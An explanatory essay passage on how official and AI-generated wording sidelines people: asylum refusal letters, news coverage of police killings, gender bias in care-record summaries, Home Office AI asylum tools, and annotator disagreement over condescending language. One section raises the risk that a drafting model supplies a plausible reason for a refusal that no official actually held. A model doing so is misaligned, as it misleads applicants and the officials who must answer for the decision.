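People are worse placed to challenge what is written about them when it is in an official file than when it is in a newspaper. The woman in Port Ellery who was quoted only in part can read the article and complain. But an official may refuse someone's asylum claim after reading a summary of her interview, and she may never learn what the summary left out.

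Administrative objectification is official wording that presents a person as a case, category or item to be processed, as in the invented line "Case 4471 has cleared intake and is ready for transfer." Suppose case 4471 is Leila Karimi, who ran a shoe repair shop. In her asylum interview, she said soldiers burned the shop after her brother joined a protest, and she handed over a photograph of the ruins.

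### The grammar of a refusal

Officials can write Leila out of her own case in several ways.

| Feature | Official wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Passive without an agent | "The claim was refused on 3 June." | "I refused your claim on 3 June." |
| Verb turned into a noun | "Removal was effected." | "Two officers put Ms Karimi on a plane." |
| Person named by file | "4471 did not report on 9 May." | "Leila Karimi did not report on 9 May." |
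| Testimony recast as an unproven claim | "She claims that her shop was allegedly burned." | "She said that soldiers burned her shop, and gave us a photograph of it." |
| Standard reason | "Insufficient evidence has been provided." | "The photograph shows a burned shop but not who set the fire." |

A passive lets the writer leave out whoever acted. Turning the verb into a noun (nominalisation) lets the writer also leave out the person acted on, as in "Removal was effected."

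A parser, a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, can count the first two features fairly well. It finds passive verbs and checks whether a phrase with "by" names the actor, which "refused by post" does not. To find nominalisations, it needs a list of nouns formed from verbs, but some of these don't usually describe an action. "Accommodation", for example, usually just means a place to live. A program can also count how often a letter refers to someone by name, category or number.

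The other two features are harder to detect automatically. "Claim" is the normal legal word for an asylum application, so counting it is a poor measure of doubt. A program can find a sentence that recurs word for word in hundreds of letters, but it can't determine from the letters whether the sentence was true of any recipient.

Counting every passive would also be uninformative, because officials write that way about everything. It is more revealing to ask whose actions lose their actor. Take this invented passage: "You failed to report on 9 May. You did not supply a translation. The claim has been refused. Removal will be arranged." Leila is the subject of both things she is blamed for, and nobody does the other two. If *O* is the share of a party's actions that a letter describes without naming that party, the useful figure is the difference:

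$$\Delta = O_{\text{authority}} - O_{\text{applicant}} = \frac{2}{2} - \frac{0}{2} = 1$$

A letter that used the passive equally for both sides would score about 0. A person or program still has to work out from context who refused the claim and who will arrange the removal.

### The missing police officer

The best evidence that such wording affects readers comes from American television news. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, studied the captions of news broadcasts from 2013 to 2019, which covered about 6,000 killings by police and 8,000 by civilians. They took "a police officer killed a man" as the plain version and looked for four ways of making the officer less prominent:

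- a passive: "a man was killed by a police officer"
- a passive without an agent: "a man was killed"
- a nominalisation: "deadly officer-involved shooting"
- an intransitive verb, which needs no cause: "a man dies"

Using semantic role labelling, described earlier, they found at least one of the four forms in 35.6 per cent of stories about police killings and 28.8 per cent of stories about other homicides. The gap was wider in the first sentence of a story, where such wording was 40 per cent more common for police killings. The researchers only used homicides where the story identified a suspect, because reporters often don't know who committed a murder and so have a good reason to leave the killer out.

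They then showed 2,402 people a news story about a police killing, with the key sentence in the active voice, in one of the two passives or with an intransitive verb. When the story did not say the victim was armed, people who read the less direct versions held the officer less responsible, supported penalties less and more often thought the shooting justified. The effect was larger when the officer was less prominent in the sentence. When the story said the victim was armed, the effects were smaller, and only the versions that left out the officer made a significant difference. This is another reason to count missing agents rather than all passives.

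The wording probably originates with the police. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found no sign that a news station's ownership or political leaning explained it, but stories were vaguer when the police department's statement was vaguer. In one such statement, the Los Angeles police reported that officers "found a 14 year old female victim who was struck by gunfire". A police bullet had gone through a dressing-room wall and killed her. *Adding Insult to Injury* (2022) examined deaths in 2016 in which the victim posed no threat when killed. Officials' first statements often obscured the use of force or presented the victim as dangerous, much as security framing does with migrants. A language model that summarises a case file also starts from officials' wording, and may well reproduce it.

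Participants in the experiment judged the officer, so the results show that agentless wording protects whoever acted, but not that it made readers think less of the person who died. In Leila's letter, the closest parallel is "the claim was refused", which may make it harder for her to see that somebody made a choice and that she could challenge it. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested in an experiment with refusal letters.

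### Mr Smith and Mrs Smith

A summary can also make a person less prominent while sounding considerate. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with real records from a London council, using counterfactual pairs that differed only in gender. Social workers wrote the records between 2010 and 2020 to describe the needs of older people, whose average age was 82.5.

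Meta's language model Llama 3 rewrote each record for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and everything else stayed the same. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, and records that would make no sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

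Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma's showed many.

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The individual pairs of summaries are more alarming than the totals. In one pair, the man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the woman's summary included only her "current situation and her healthcare needs". In a third, an 84-year-old man had "no care package and poor mobility", but on the same facts the woman was "independent and able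 to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

The main problem was that Gemma left out women's conditions, not that it invented illnesses for men. Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, out of about 1.6 million opportunities. Of those 18, 11 were for women.

Two programs that rate how positive a text is both scored Gemma's summaries of women slightly higher than its summaries of men, because Gemma had left out problems the women had. The higher scores could therefore be misread as a sign that Gemma favoured women. The two programs' scores barely correlated (0.09), and Rickman rejected a third program because it scored the same record differently depending on the person's gender.

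The word "text" is so common in the women's summaries because Gemma often began them with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs." It was more likely to begin a man's summary with the man himself, as in "Mr Smith has care needs." The subject of the woman's sentence is the document, and she appears only in the possessive "Mrs Smith's."

The summaries of men were not fully respectful either. "Mr. Smith is a disabled individual" presents him as a member of a category, which is part of administrative objectification. It is still the more useful sentence, because it gives a social worker information that may get him help. A measure that penalised category labels and rewarded gentle phrasing would have scored the summaries that put women at a disadvantage higher.

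These results are more reliable than the scores for lost technical content in the study of disabled users, because word counts can differ in either direction. The lack of differences for Llama 3 also suggests that the method does not find bias everywhere. The average effect is modest, though: for men, Gemma used about 5 per cent more physical health terms and 8 per cent more mental health terms. Part of this might come from the opening phrase "The text describes", which uses up space in a summary with a strict length limit.

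Statistical significance is also a poor guide to harm in a single file. BART described women's decisions as "unwise" 12 times and men's 5 times, a difference that could be due to chance. But in one pair, it added a sentence about a woman's "unwise decisions about her care needs" and left it out for the otherwise identical man. A social worker who read that sentence might act on it.

Rickman did not test whether care workers who read such summaries would give women less help. The Gemma model was also a small, early one. According to dig.watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Google replied that Gemma was already in its third generation. A council that buys a summarising product today can't infer much from either model's score, but it could run the same test on its own records using Rickman's published code.

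### Summarising, drafting and deciding in the asylum system

A model that summarises a file affects what the official reads, and one that drafts a letter affects what the applicant reads and may also influence the reasons for the decision. A model that decides replaces the official. Governments often defend a tool by pointing out that it does not decide. This is true of most tools, but it does not address the effects of summarising and drafting.

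The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers two tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises policy documents to answer questions about conditions in applicants' home countries. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, all asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summarising tool since April 2026. The group campaigns against both.

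The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots from 2024. Caseworkers given AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, and an AI search tool saved 37 minutes per case. In a sample, decisions made with the tools were about as good as those made without them. In a survey with only 26 responses, 77 per cent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but just 42 per cent thought they contained the right amount of information.

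In the pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore showed, at most, that caseworkers' decisions are no worse when they use summaries an expert has already checked.

Such checks are now rare. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026, which the campaigners estimate was 0.3 per cent of the cases in that period. At the first review, 22 per cent failed. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed, about 15 per cent of the 203. These rates are not strictly comparable with the pilot's 9 per cent, because the standards may have differed.

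*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) draws on the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests to describe the form reviewers use to mark the summaries. One of its five criteria is whether a summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low score on that criterion can't make the summary fail. A summary fails only if it scores poorly for factual consistency or is judged to be no use for getting to know the case. A summary of Leila's interview could cover the fire but omit her brother's protest, which is the reason the soldiers came. Everything in it would be accurate, and a reviewer might well find it useful, but it would present her only as someone whose shop burned down.

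The Home Office responds that people remain in charge. Norris (2026) stated in *Asylum*, a minister's written reply to a parliamentary question, that officials cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a similar statement from October, when the inspector of borders and immigration was considering whether to investigate. The department also checks each month whether caseworkers have read all the evidence. But Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, point out that nobody requires caseworkers to compare a summary with the transcript. Illingworth adds that the 23 minutes were saved on reading transcripts, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. This slightly overstates the point, because people can read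 a long document faster once they know what it is about, but summaries still seem likely to replace some of the reading.

Neither approved AI tool drafts decision letters, but *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. The rules forbid using Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents. In a survey in the summer of 2025, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones in their interviewing or decision-making.

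The published evaluation covers time, accuracy, confidence and the quality of decisions, but not wording. The Home Office could easily check whether the summaries contain more agentless passives than the transcripts, or turn "she said" into "she claims", because it has both documents for every case.

The inspection also shows that factors other than AI turn asylum seekers into cases. In the year to October 2025, only 54 per cent of sampled decisions met the Home Office's standard for satisfactory work. Inspectors found interviewers asking applicants to limit their answers, under a policy that set a two-hour target for each interview. Even a flawless summary of such an interview would omit anything Leila had no time to say. If the tools save as much time as the pilot suggested, the Home Office could use some of it for longer interviews.

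Other governments have automated different steps. In 2024 Nevada approved a contract with Google for a system that reads transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and drafts rulings for an official to check. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used AI to sort letters from benefit claimants and pick out people who may need urgent help, which affects who gets attention first but not the wording of the reply. Canadian immigration officers have used a program called Chinook, which the government says contains no AI. It can still supply standard wording for refusals, so a department can send thousands of people the same reason without using a language model.

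### In defence of "the applicant"

Civil servants have good reasons to write impersonally. A caseworker who writes freely may moralise, telling a man who lost his job that he should have tried harder to keep it. "The form was not received" is kinder than "You did not send the form", and more accurate if the post may have lost it. A case number stops an official from mixing up two people called Mohammed Ali. Writing "she claims" can be honest when the official cannot know what happened.

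Standard wording also supports equal treatment. If two people are refused for the same reason, it is fair to tell them so in the same words, whether or not the caseworker liked them. Gemma's summaries are a reason to standardise more. A form with fixed boxes for diagnoses, mobility and current care would have made it much harder to report a man's chest infection and leave out a woman's.

The defence is right about tone, but it does not excuse a letter that tells the applicant nothing. Here are two invented refusals for Leila:

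> Dear Leila, thank you so much for sharing your story with us. We know how brave you have been, and we have thought very carefully about everything you said. Sadly, we can't say yes this time.

> The applicant's claim is refused. It is accepted that her shop burned down in March. It is not accepted that soldiers were responsible, because the police report in the file gives the cause as faulty wiring. The decision was made by the Northfield casework team. An appeal must reach the tribunal by 17 June.

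The first letter would score better on almost any measure of wording. It has Leila's name, a warm tone and active verbs, and it uses "we" to take responsibility. The second calls her "the applicant" and uses many passive verbs. But only the second letter gives the facts of her own case, the reason for the refusal, who decided and how to contest it. She can challenge that reason, for instance by pointing out that the police who wrote the report work for the same government as the soldiers.

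Those four items are a better test than tone, and they allow for the civil servants' concerns. The letter need not name an official, who might face threats, as long as it identifies a team that has to answer for the decision. A program can check fairly reliably for a deadline, a tribunal and a responsible office. It can also look for personal details, but the reason is harder to check.

### Why the reason needs the file

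A third letter reads: "You told us that soldiers burned your shop. We have considered this carefully, but your claim is refused because insufficient evidence has been provided." A program that counted personal details and causal words would pass this letter, since it contains a fact from Leila's life and the word "because". Yet the stated reason has nothing to do with her shop. A reader can check this by attaching the same reason to ten other refused claims. If it fits them all equally well, it does not explain why hers was refused.

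A specific reason can be wrong too. The second letter would be worthless if the police report concerned a different fire, or if the file also held a fire brigade report that mentioned petrol. Nobody could find either problem by any analysis of the letter alone. A checker has to open the file, list the facts that matter to the claim, and mark each one as accepted, rejected with a reason, or ignored in the letter. Counting the ignored facts isn't enough, because her brother's protest matters far more than the shop's opening hours.

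Another test for letters that a model drafts is to remove the police report from the file and generate the letter again. If the model still blames faulty wiring, the reason did not come from the evidence. If it gives some other confident reason for the same refusal, that suggests it will justify whatever outcome it is given. This is the main danger of letting a model draft the letter after an official has decided. The official may have refused Leila on a hunch, and the model can supply a respectable reason that nobody had. Requiring officials to record their reasons before drafting begins would make this substitution visible.

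The comparison must also use the original transcript, because if the summary omitted the protest, a letter that ignored it would still match the summary. Leila is the person most likely to notice the omission. Asylum seekers in Britain can correct the record of their interview, but as Illingworth points out, they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI was used. Officials could send her the summary along with the interview record and ask what is missing. Translating it and handling her corrections would take up some of the 23 minutes.

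## Who should judge, and what should be done when judges disagree?

Leila can use the transcript of her interview to check whether a summary is accurate, but not to settle whether a sentence about her is condescending. Two careful readers who agree on every fact may still disagree about that. Many of the detectors and measures described so far depend on such judgements, because researchers used people's labels to train or check them.

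### Why subtle wording divides people

For *Latent Hatred* (2021), three crowd workers sorted each tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. At least two agreed on 95.3 per cent of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6 per cent. The final labels don't show that the workers disagreed on more than half of the tweets.

Subtle wording seems to increase this disagreement. In *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, about 16 per cent of the implicitly hateful tweets needed discussion beyond a majority vote, compared with 6 per cent of the explicitly hateful ones. Agreement was lowest on tweets with political or historical allusions, which only some annotators recognised.

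Every annotator can see an insult, but to find the remark about Daniel's shopping condescending, a reader has to notice how little the writer expected of him. A reader who also expects little of wheelchair users may not notice. Questions about stereotypes are difficult for a similar reason. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines African American Language in the text used to train language models. Its annotators' agreement was 0.75 on dialect but −0.02 on whether a text reinforced stereotypes, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

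Slurs can be hard to judge too. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked Black people, LGBTQ people and women about posts containing slurs that some members of these groups use among themselves. Agreement within each group was between 0.06 and 0.21, partly because the posts rarely revealed who had written them. In *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), annotators agreed more on implicit hate than on explicit hate, possibly because their instructions explained implicit hate at greater length.

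### Carelessness, instructions and experience

Two annotators might disagree about the sentence about Daniel for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different response. One of them may have skimmed the sentence. The instructions may not have specified whether a compliment can be condescending. Or one of them may use a wheelchair and hear remarks like this every week.

| Reason for disagreement | How to check | What to do |
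|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Show annotators the same sentence again later | Discard or repeat unreliable answers |
| Unclear instructions | Rewrite them and try them on new annotators | Add definitions and examples |
| Different standing or experience | See whether consistent annotators with clear instructions still disagree | Keep both answers and record who gave them |

Carelessness is common enough to matter, but it does not explain all disagreement between judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four tasks. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), gender studies students labelled abuse of chatbots, and on the subtler questions they agreed with their own earlier answers more than with one another, which suggests they were applying different standards.

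Better instructions can greatly improve agreement between judges. The three annotators in the audit of hiring conversations agreed much more after discussing the definitions, though some of the increase may have come from annotators giving way to one another. Giving the improved definitions to three new annotators would show how much of the increase came from the definitions.

Some disagreement remains because people's experience differs. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), labels differed between annotators' countries for 692 of 1,580 posts, often because of sarcasm or a topic that was divisive in one country. For *ToxiREX* (2026), researchers sorted individual disagreements by cause, such as a mistake, a difference in perspective, or a result of an earlier disagreement. This was so slow that they did it for only part of the English data.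 The results also depend on who does the sorting, since a researcher who does not share an annotator's experience may take a sincere objection for a mistake.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Several studies in earlier sections measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the disagreement that researchers observe, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement they would expect if the same answers were shuffled at random among the texts. Suppose three annotators decide whether four invented sentences are condescending:

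| Sentence | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall we pop our cardigan on, sweetheart?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It is so inspiring that Daniel does his own shopping." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Let me carry those bags for you, Daniel." | Yes | No | No |
| "The shop closes at six." | No | No | No |

Three answers to a sentence make three pairs, so the four sentences give 12 pairs. The answers differ in four of these pairs, two from the second sentence and two from the third, so *D*ₒ is 4/12, or 0.333. Six of the 12 answers are "yes" and six are "no". The 12 answers can form 66 pairs, of which 6 × 6 = 36 differ, so *D*ₑ is 36/66, or 0.545. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.333/0.545, or about 0.39.

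Krippendorff's alpha suits this work because it can handle several annotators, missing answers and ordered ratings. On a five-point scale, for example, it can treat a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 1 and a 2.

But alpha depends on how common the thing being judged is. Suppose two annotators read 100 sentences and each marks four as condescending, with only one in common. They agree on 94 of the 100 sentences, yet alpha is 0.22, because two people who rarely say "yes" would agree on most sentences by chance. Condescension is rare in most collections of text, so a low alpha partly reflects that rarity.

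### Two against five

Suppose seven annotators read the sentence about Daniel. Two use wheelchairs and call it condescending, and the other five, who are not disabled, see a pleasant compliment. By majority vote, the dataset records the sentence as "not condescending", and a program trained on the dataset learns that such praise is fine.

Choosing the annotators at random would not prevent this. If 12 per cent of adults are disabled, only about one in 190 randomly chosen seven-person panels would have a disabled majority. A majority vote would nearly always measure what non-disabled people think of remarks about disabled people.

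One alternative is to record the share of annotators who objected, here 2/7 or 29 per cent. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) suggests that this helps programs learn. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part, and majority voting tended to label implicit enthymemes as not enthymemes. A program trained on the full spread of answers found 70.6 per cent of the implicit ones, compared with 60.8 per cent for a program trained on majority labels. The training method also differed, which may explain some of the improvement.

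Yet 29 per cent could also mean that two annotators carelessly pressed the wrong button. The dataset therefore has to show that both disabled annotators objected and none of the others did. Even that is weak evidence about disabled people in general, because if they were evenly split on the remark, two chosen at random would both object a quarter of the time. More disabled people should be asked.

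Annotators' beliefs matter as well as their identity, as Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) showed in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 Americans to rate fifteen posts, five of them anti-Black but free of swear words, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these five posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.574). Black and White annotators' ratings of racism did not differ significantly, though Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5).

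The correlation is partly built in, because the scale measures how far people deny that racial inequality exists, and people who deny it would naturally see less racism in a post. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found a weaker link in the same direction. The correlation still suggests that counting annotators by race is not enough to show that a panel is balanced.

### Disabled people as judges

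Before leading the hiring audit, Mahika Phutane compared disabled people's judgements with those of language models. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments and 25 non-ableist ones. 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans each rated up to ten comments on ten-point scales, and four language models rated all 200.

| Average rating | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
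|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled people did. The models' ratings differed from one another by more than that.

Some of the largest gaps between disabled raters and the models concerned compliments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The models could also be too severe. Disabled raters gave a post explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur 1.33 for ableism, while Claude gave it 6.6. A filter based on such scores might remove the post about the slur but allow the comment about autism.

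The figures for single comments are rough, because each comment had only six or seven disabled raters on average. The researchers apparently did not match raters to comments by disability, so someone with dyslexia might have judged a remark about blindness. They also found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people complained of ableism. This favours comments that disabled people dislike, and probably widens the gap between disabled and non-disabled people's ratings.

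*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) matched people to texts more closely. GPT-4o wrote short stories about characters with seven kinds of disability. For each story, 15 to 18 people with that disability, all with some training in disability or diversity, marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested a correction. Agreement among them was low, ranging from 0.18 for reduced mobility to 0.40 for intellectual and learning disabilities.

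The researchers kept any phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason, rather than requiring a majority. Under this rule, the two wheelchair users would have been enough to flag the remark about Daniel. But a threshold of two becomes easier to reach as more people take part. If each of 16 annotators has a 5 per cent chance of marking a harmless phrase, at least two will mark it about 19 per cent of the time. The rule therefore suits a writing tool that offers suggestions better than a filter that deletes posts.

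A second group of more than a hundred disabled people then compared these annotations with GPT-4o's, believing that both came from an AI. They agreed with each set about 72 per cent of the time, but 43.9 per cent preferred GPT-4o's annotations overall, 23.4 per cent preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference. Participants liked GPT-4o's clear and consistent style, but some found that the human annotations better reflected disabled people's lives.

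This is weak evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge. The human version merged many people's views, but GPT-4o also drafted that merger, which the researchers then edited, keeping both views where people disagreed. Some readers complained that the human version's corrections did not match its explanations, probably because it combined several people's answers. Participants also rated only the sentences that each version had flagged, so the study does not show what either missed. Disabled readers withheld agreement from more than a quarter of the judgements based on the views of people with the same disability, which may be the more interesting result.

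### Predicting the dissenters

Another way to preserve disagreement is to train a program to predict each annotator's answers separately, an approach researchers call perspectivism. In principle, the program could estimate how the two wheelchair users would label thousands of sentences they have never seen.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested fifteen such programs on 46 datasets. They scored each annotator's disagreement as the average share of other annotators who answered differently on the same text. The programs made larger errors for annotators with higher scores. Each standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by about 2.5 per cent of its maximum, an effect that is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. Having more answers from a person did not significantly improve the predictions for that person.

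These programs therefore do worst on the people whom a majority vote overrides. Some of the effect may come from carelessness, because someone who answers at random will often disagree with others and be impossible to predict. Repeating some questions and leaving out annotators who contradict themselves would show how much. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want better predictions could write instructions that increase agreement. This is good advice if the instructions are unclear, but pressing the two wheelchair users to agree with the other five would improve the predictions by discarding what those two know.

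### Can a model speak for a group?

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that language models can sometimes estimate a group's view better than a few of its members can. They asked models questions such as what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

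The comparison is fair, but it sets a low bar. If a share *p* of a group objects to a remark and a researcher asks *k* members at random, the expected squared error of their average is:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

Suppose 60 per cent of disabled people would object to the remark about Daniel. Estimating that share by asking four of them gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06, or a typical error of about 24 percentage points. A model that is typically off by 24 points is as accurate as asking four people. Asking 24 people would reduce the typical error to 10 points, but asking the same model again would help little because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

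The models did worse on smaller and more specific groups. Most were also worse than people at estimating how non-binary people's reactions to a comment would differ from men's. Longer reasoning could increase a model's errors, because the model tended to switch from estimating what people would say to applying a definition of toxicity. Amin and colleagues accept that the people affected need to take part in some decisions, however accurate the estimate.

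The evidence for asking a model to play an individual is worse. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) used tweets about Brexit labelled by three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background. Agreement among the six people was 0.35. When Llama 2 played all six, agreement was between 0.58 and 0.81, so the model removed much of the disagreement that the dataset was meant to preserve. The persona of a male Muslim migrant most resembled two of the Western researchers. However, Llama 2 is very old, and one of the prompts asked about hate "towards Brexit", which is a strange way to ask about hatred of immigrants.

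In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) gave models personas with a gender, age, ethnicity, education and region before asking whether tweets were sexist. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 76 to 75 per cent in English and from 75 to 77 per cent in Spanish, while a large Llama model's fell from 64 to 58 per cent in Spanish. However, the researchers seem to have scored the answers against a majority label, so a persona that accurately reproduced a minority's view would have been marked wrong.

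They also report that demographics explain 8 per cent of the variation in people's labels. That figure includes random error, and their published variances suggest that it is nearly all error. Demographics are therefore a poor guide to how someone will judge a tweet. This fits the finding by Sap and colleagues that beliefs matter more than race, and the earlier evidence that models answering as members of a group often resemble outsiders' imitations of that group.

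### Whose judgement should count

The best argument for giving members of the group the final say is that they know things other annotators don't. A wheelchair user knows how often strangers congratulate him for buying milk, and what they tend to assume next. He also has to live with the results if a program is trained to treat such remarks as harmless.

Members of a group can themselves share the prejudice against it. One blind participant told Smith and colleagues, "I learned that I can be ableist without even realizing it". Another participant objected to the whole exercise because disabled people "are a lot more resilient than you're giving us credit for". It isn't obvious which of the two better represents disabled people. Chance and colleagues found low agreement within groups, which also shows that one member cannot speak for the rest. However, they gave their annotators no training,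 so some of the disagreement may have come from the instructions.

Trained experts agree with one another more than crowd workers do. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), agreement on whether a comment targeted someone was 0.58 among experts and 0.36 among crowd workers. But experts can agree and still be wrong. Annotators who perfectly followed the instructions for the 2024 dehumanisation dataset, described earlier, would all miss the example of the woman with the cardigan.

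Keeping every answer avoids choosing between these people too early, but an editor must still decide whether to print the sentence about Daniel. The choice of judge should depend on the question. Trained annotators can decide whether a sentence fits a written definition, such as praise for an everyday task. Disabled people should judge whether such praise demeans them, and they should also help write the definition. The share of them who must object before anyone acts can depend on how serious a mistake would be. A writing assistant could reasonably query a phrase that a third of them dislike, since the writer can ignore the query, but deleting someone's post should require much broader agreement.

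Asking the same people again and again also creates problems. Only 21 of the 54 people who signed up to annotate slurs for Chance and colleagues finished, and reading abuse aimed at one's own group is unpleasant. Phutane and colleagues worded their questions in the third person, let participants skip questions or leave, offered mental health resources and paid up to $10 for about 15 minutes.

Researchers can also ask for less of this work. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes programs that predict which texts will divide annotators, so that those texts can go to more people or to experts. This would spare disabled annotators from reading thousands of sentences like "The shop closes at six". However, a program trained on majority votes might also classify the remark about Daniel as uncontroversial, so disabled annotators should still see a random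 sample of the sentences it classifies that way.

### What a dataset should report

Researchers should first report how many judges they used, how they recruited and trained them, and which judges belong to the group that each text concerns. Where beliefs are likely to matter, as they did for Sap and colleagues, a short questionnaire about them would be more informative than demographics alone. If the group is small, researchers should publish these details only in combined form, because "deafblind, aged 70 to 75, from Port Ellery" could identify one person.

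It should also give agreement within each group and between groups, along with each annotator's answers. Both kinds of agreement matter because an overall alpha would be low both if everyone were confused and if two groups each agreed perfectly but disagreed with each other.

Unresolved texts should stay in the dataset with a label of their own. Dropping them could remove a large part of the data. In HateXplain, a widely used hate speech dataset, annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 training posts, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports. For the remark about Daniel, the entry might look like this:

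| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Annotators | Two wheelchair users, five non-disabled people |
| Called it condescending | 2 of 2 wheelchair users, 0 of 5 others |
| Same answer a week later | 7 of 7 |
| Status | Unresolved; ask more wheelchair users |

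## Can language models judge the subtle cases?

An organisation can easily ask a few more wheelchair users about one sentence, but it can't have a panel review everything a busy chatbot writes. An LLM judge, like the one in the audit of hiring conversations, is much cheaper. That judge agreed fairly well with human labels on infantilisation, but other judges have done worse when their instructions were vaguer or the condescension sounded kinder.

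### Writing the instructions

To compare models with human coders, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used a prompt with seven parts. Here is how those parts might look for a judge of praise:

| Part | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an experienced reader of writing about disability. |
| Topic | We want to know whether praise implies low expectations. |
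| Data | The texts come from a charity's newsletters. |
| Category | Praise is condescending if it treats an everyday task as an achievement because the person is disabled. |
| Rules | Praise for something most people find hard, such as a marathon, does not count. |
| Labels | Answer "condescending" or "not condescending". |
| Reasoning | Before answering, work out what the person did and what the writer seems to have expected. |

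Researchers often add a few labelled examples to the prompt and ask the model for a confidence score and a short reason, in a fixed format that a program can read. People then label a sample of the texts, and the researchers use part of it to improve the prompt and the rest to test the model. The wording of a definition also affects human coders. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague definition, their coders agreed more with each other and with the models.

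A language model's main advantage over a word list is that its prompt can include other documents. If a manager offers Kiran a screen reader, the researcher can attach Kiran's job application so that the model can check whether she asked for one. But the model can use only what the researcher supplies. If the prompt leaves out that the woman with the cardigan is 82, the question about pudding could be one a nursery worker asks a child.

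### How Claude passed 80 per cent

Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hate Speech*, tested four models on social media posts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini, and two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took 906 posts that an existing dataset labelled as dehumanising and mixed them with 906 others, almost half of which were hateful in some other way. In a harder test, all the other posts were hateful, and most were derogation, which insults or demeans a group.

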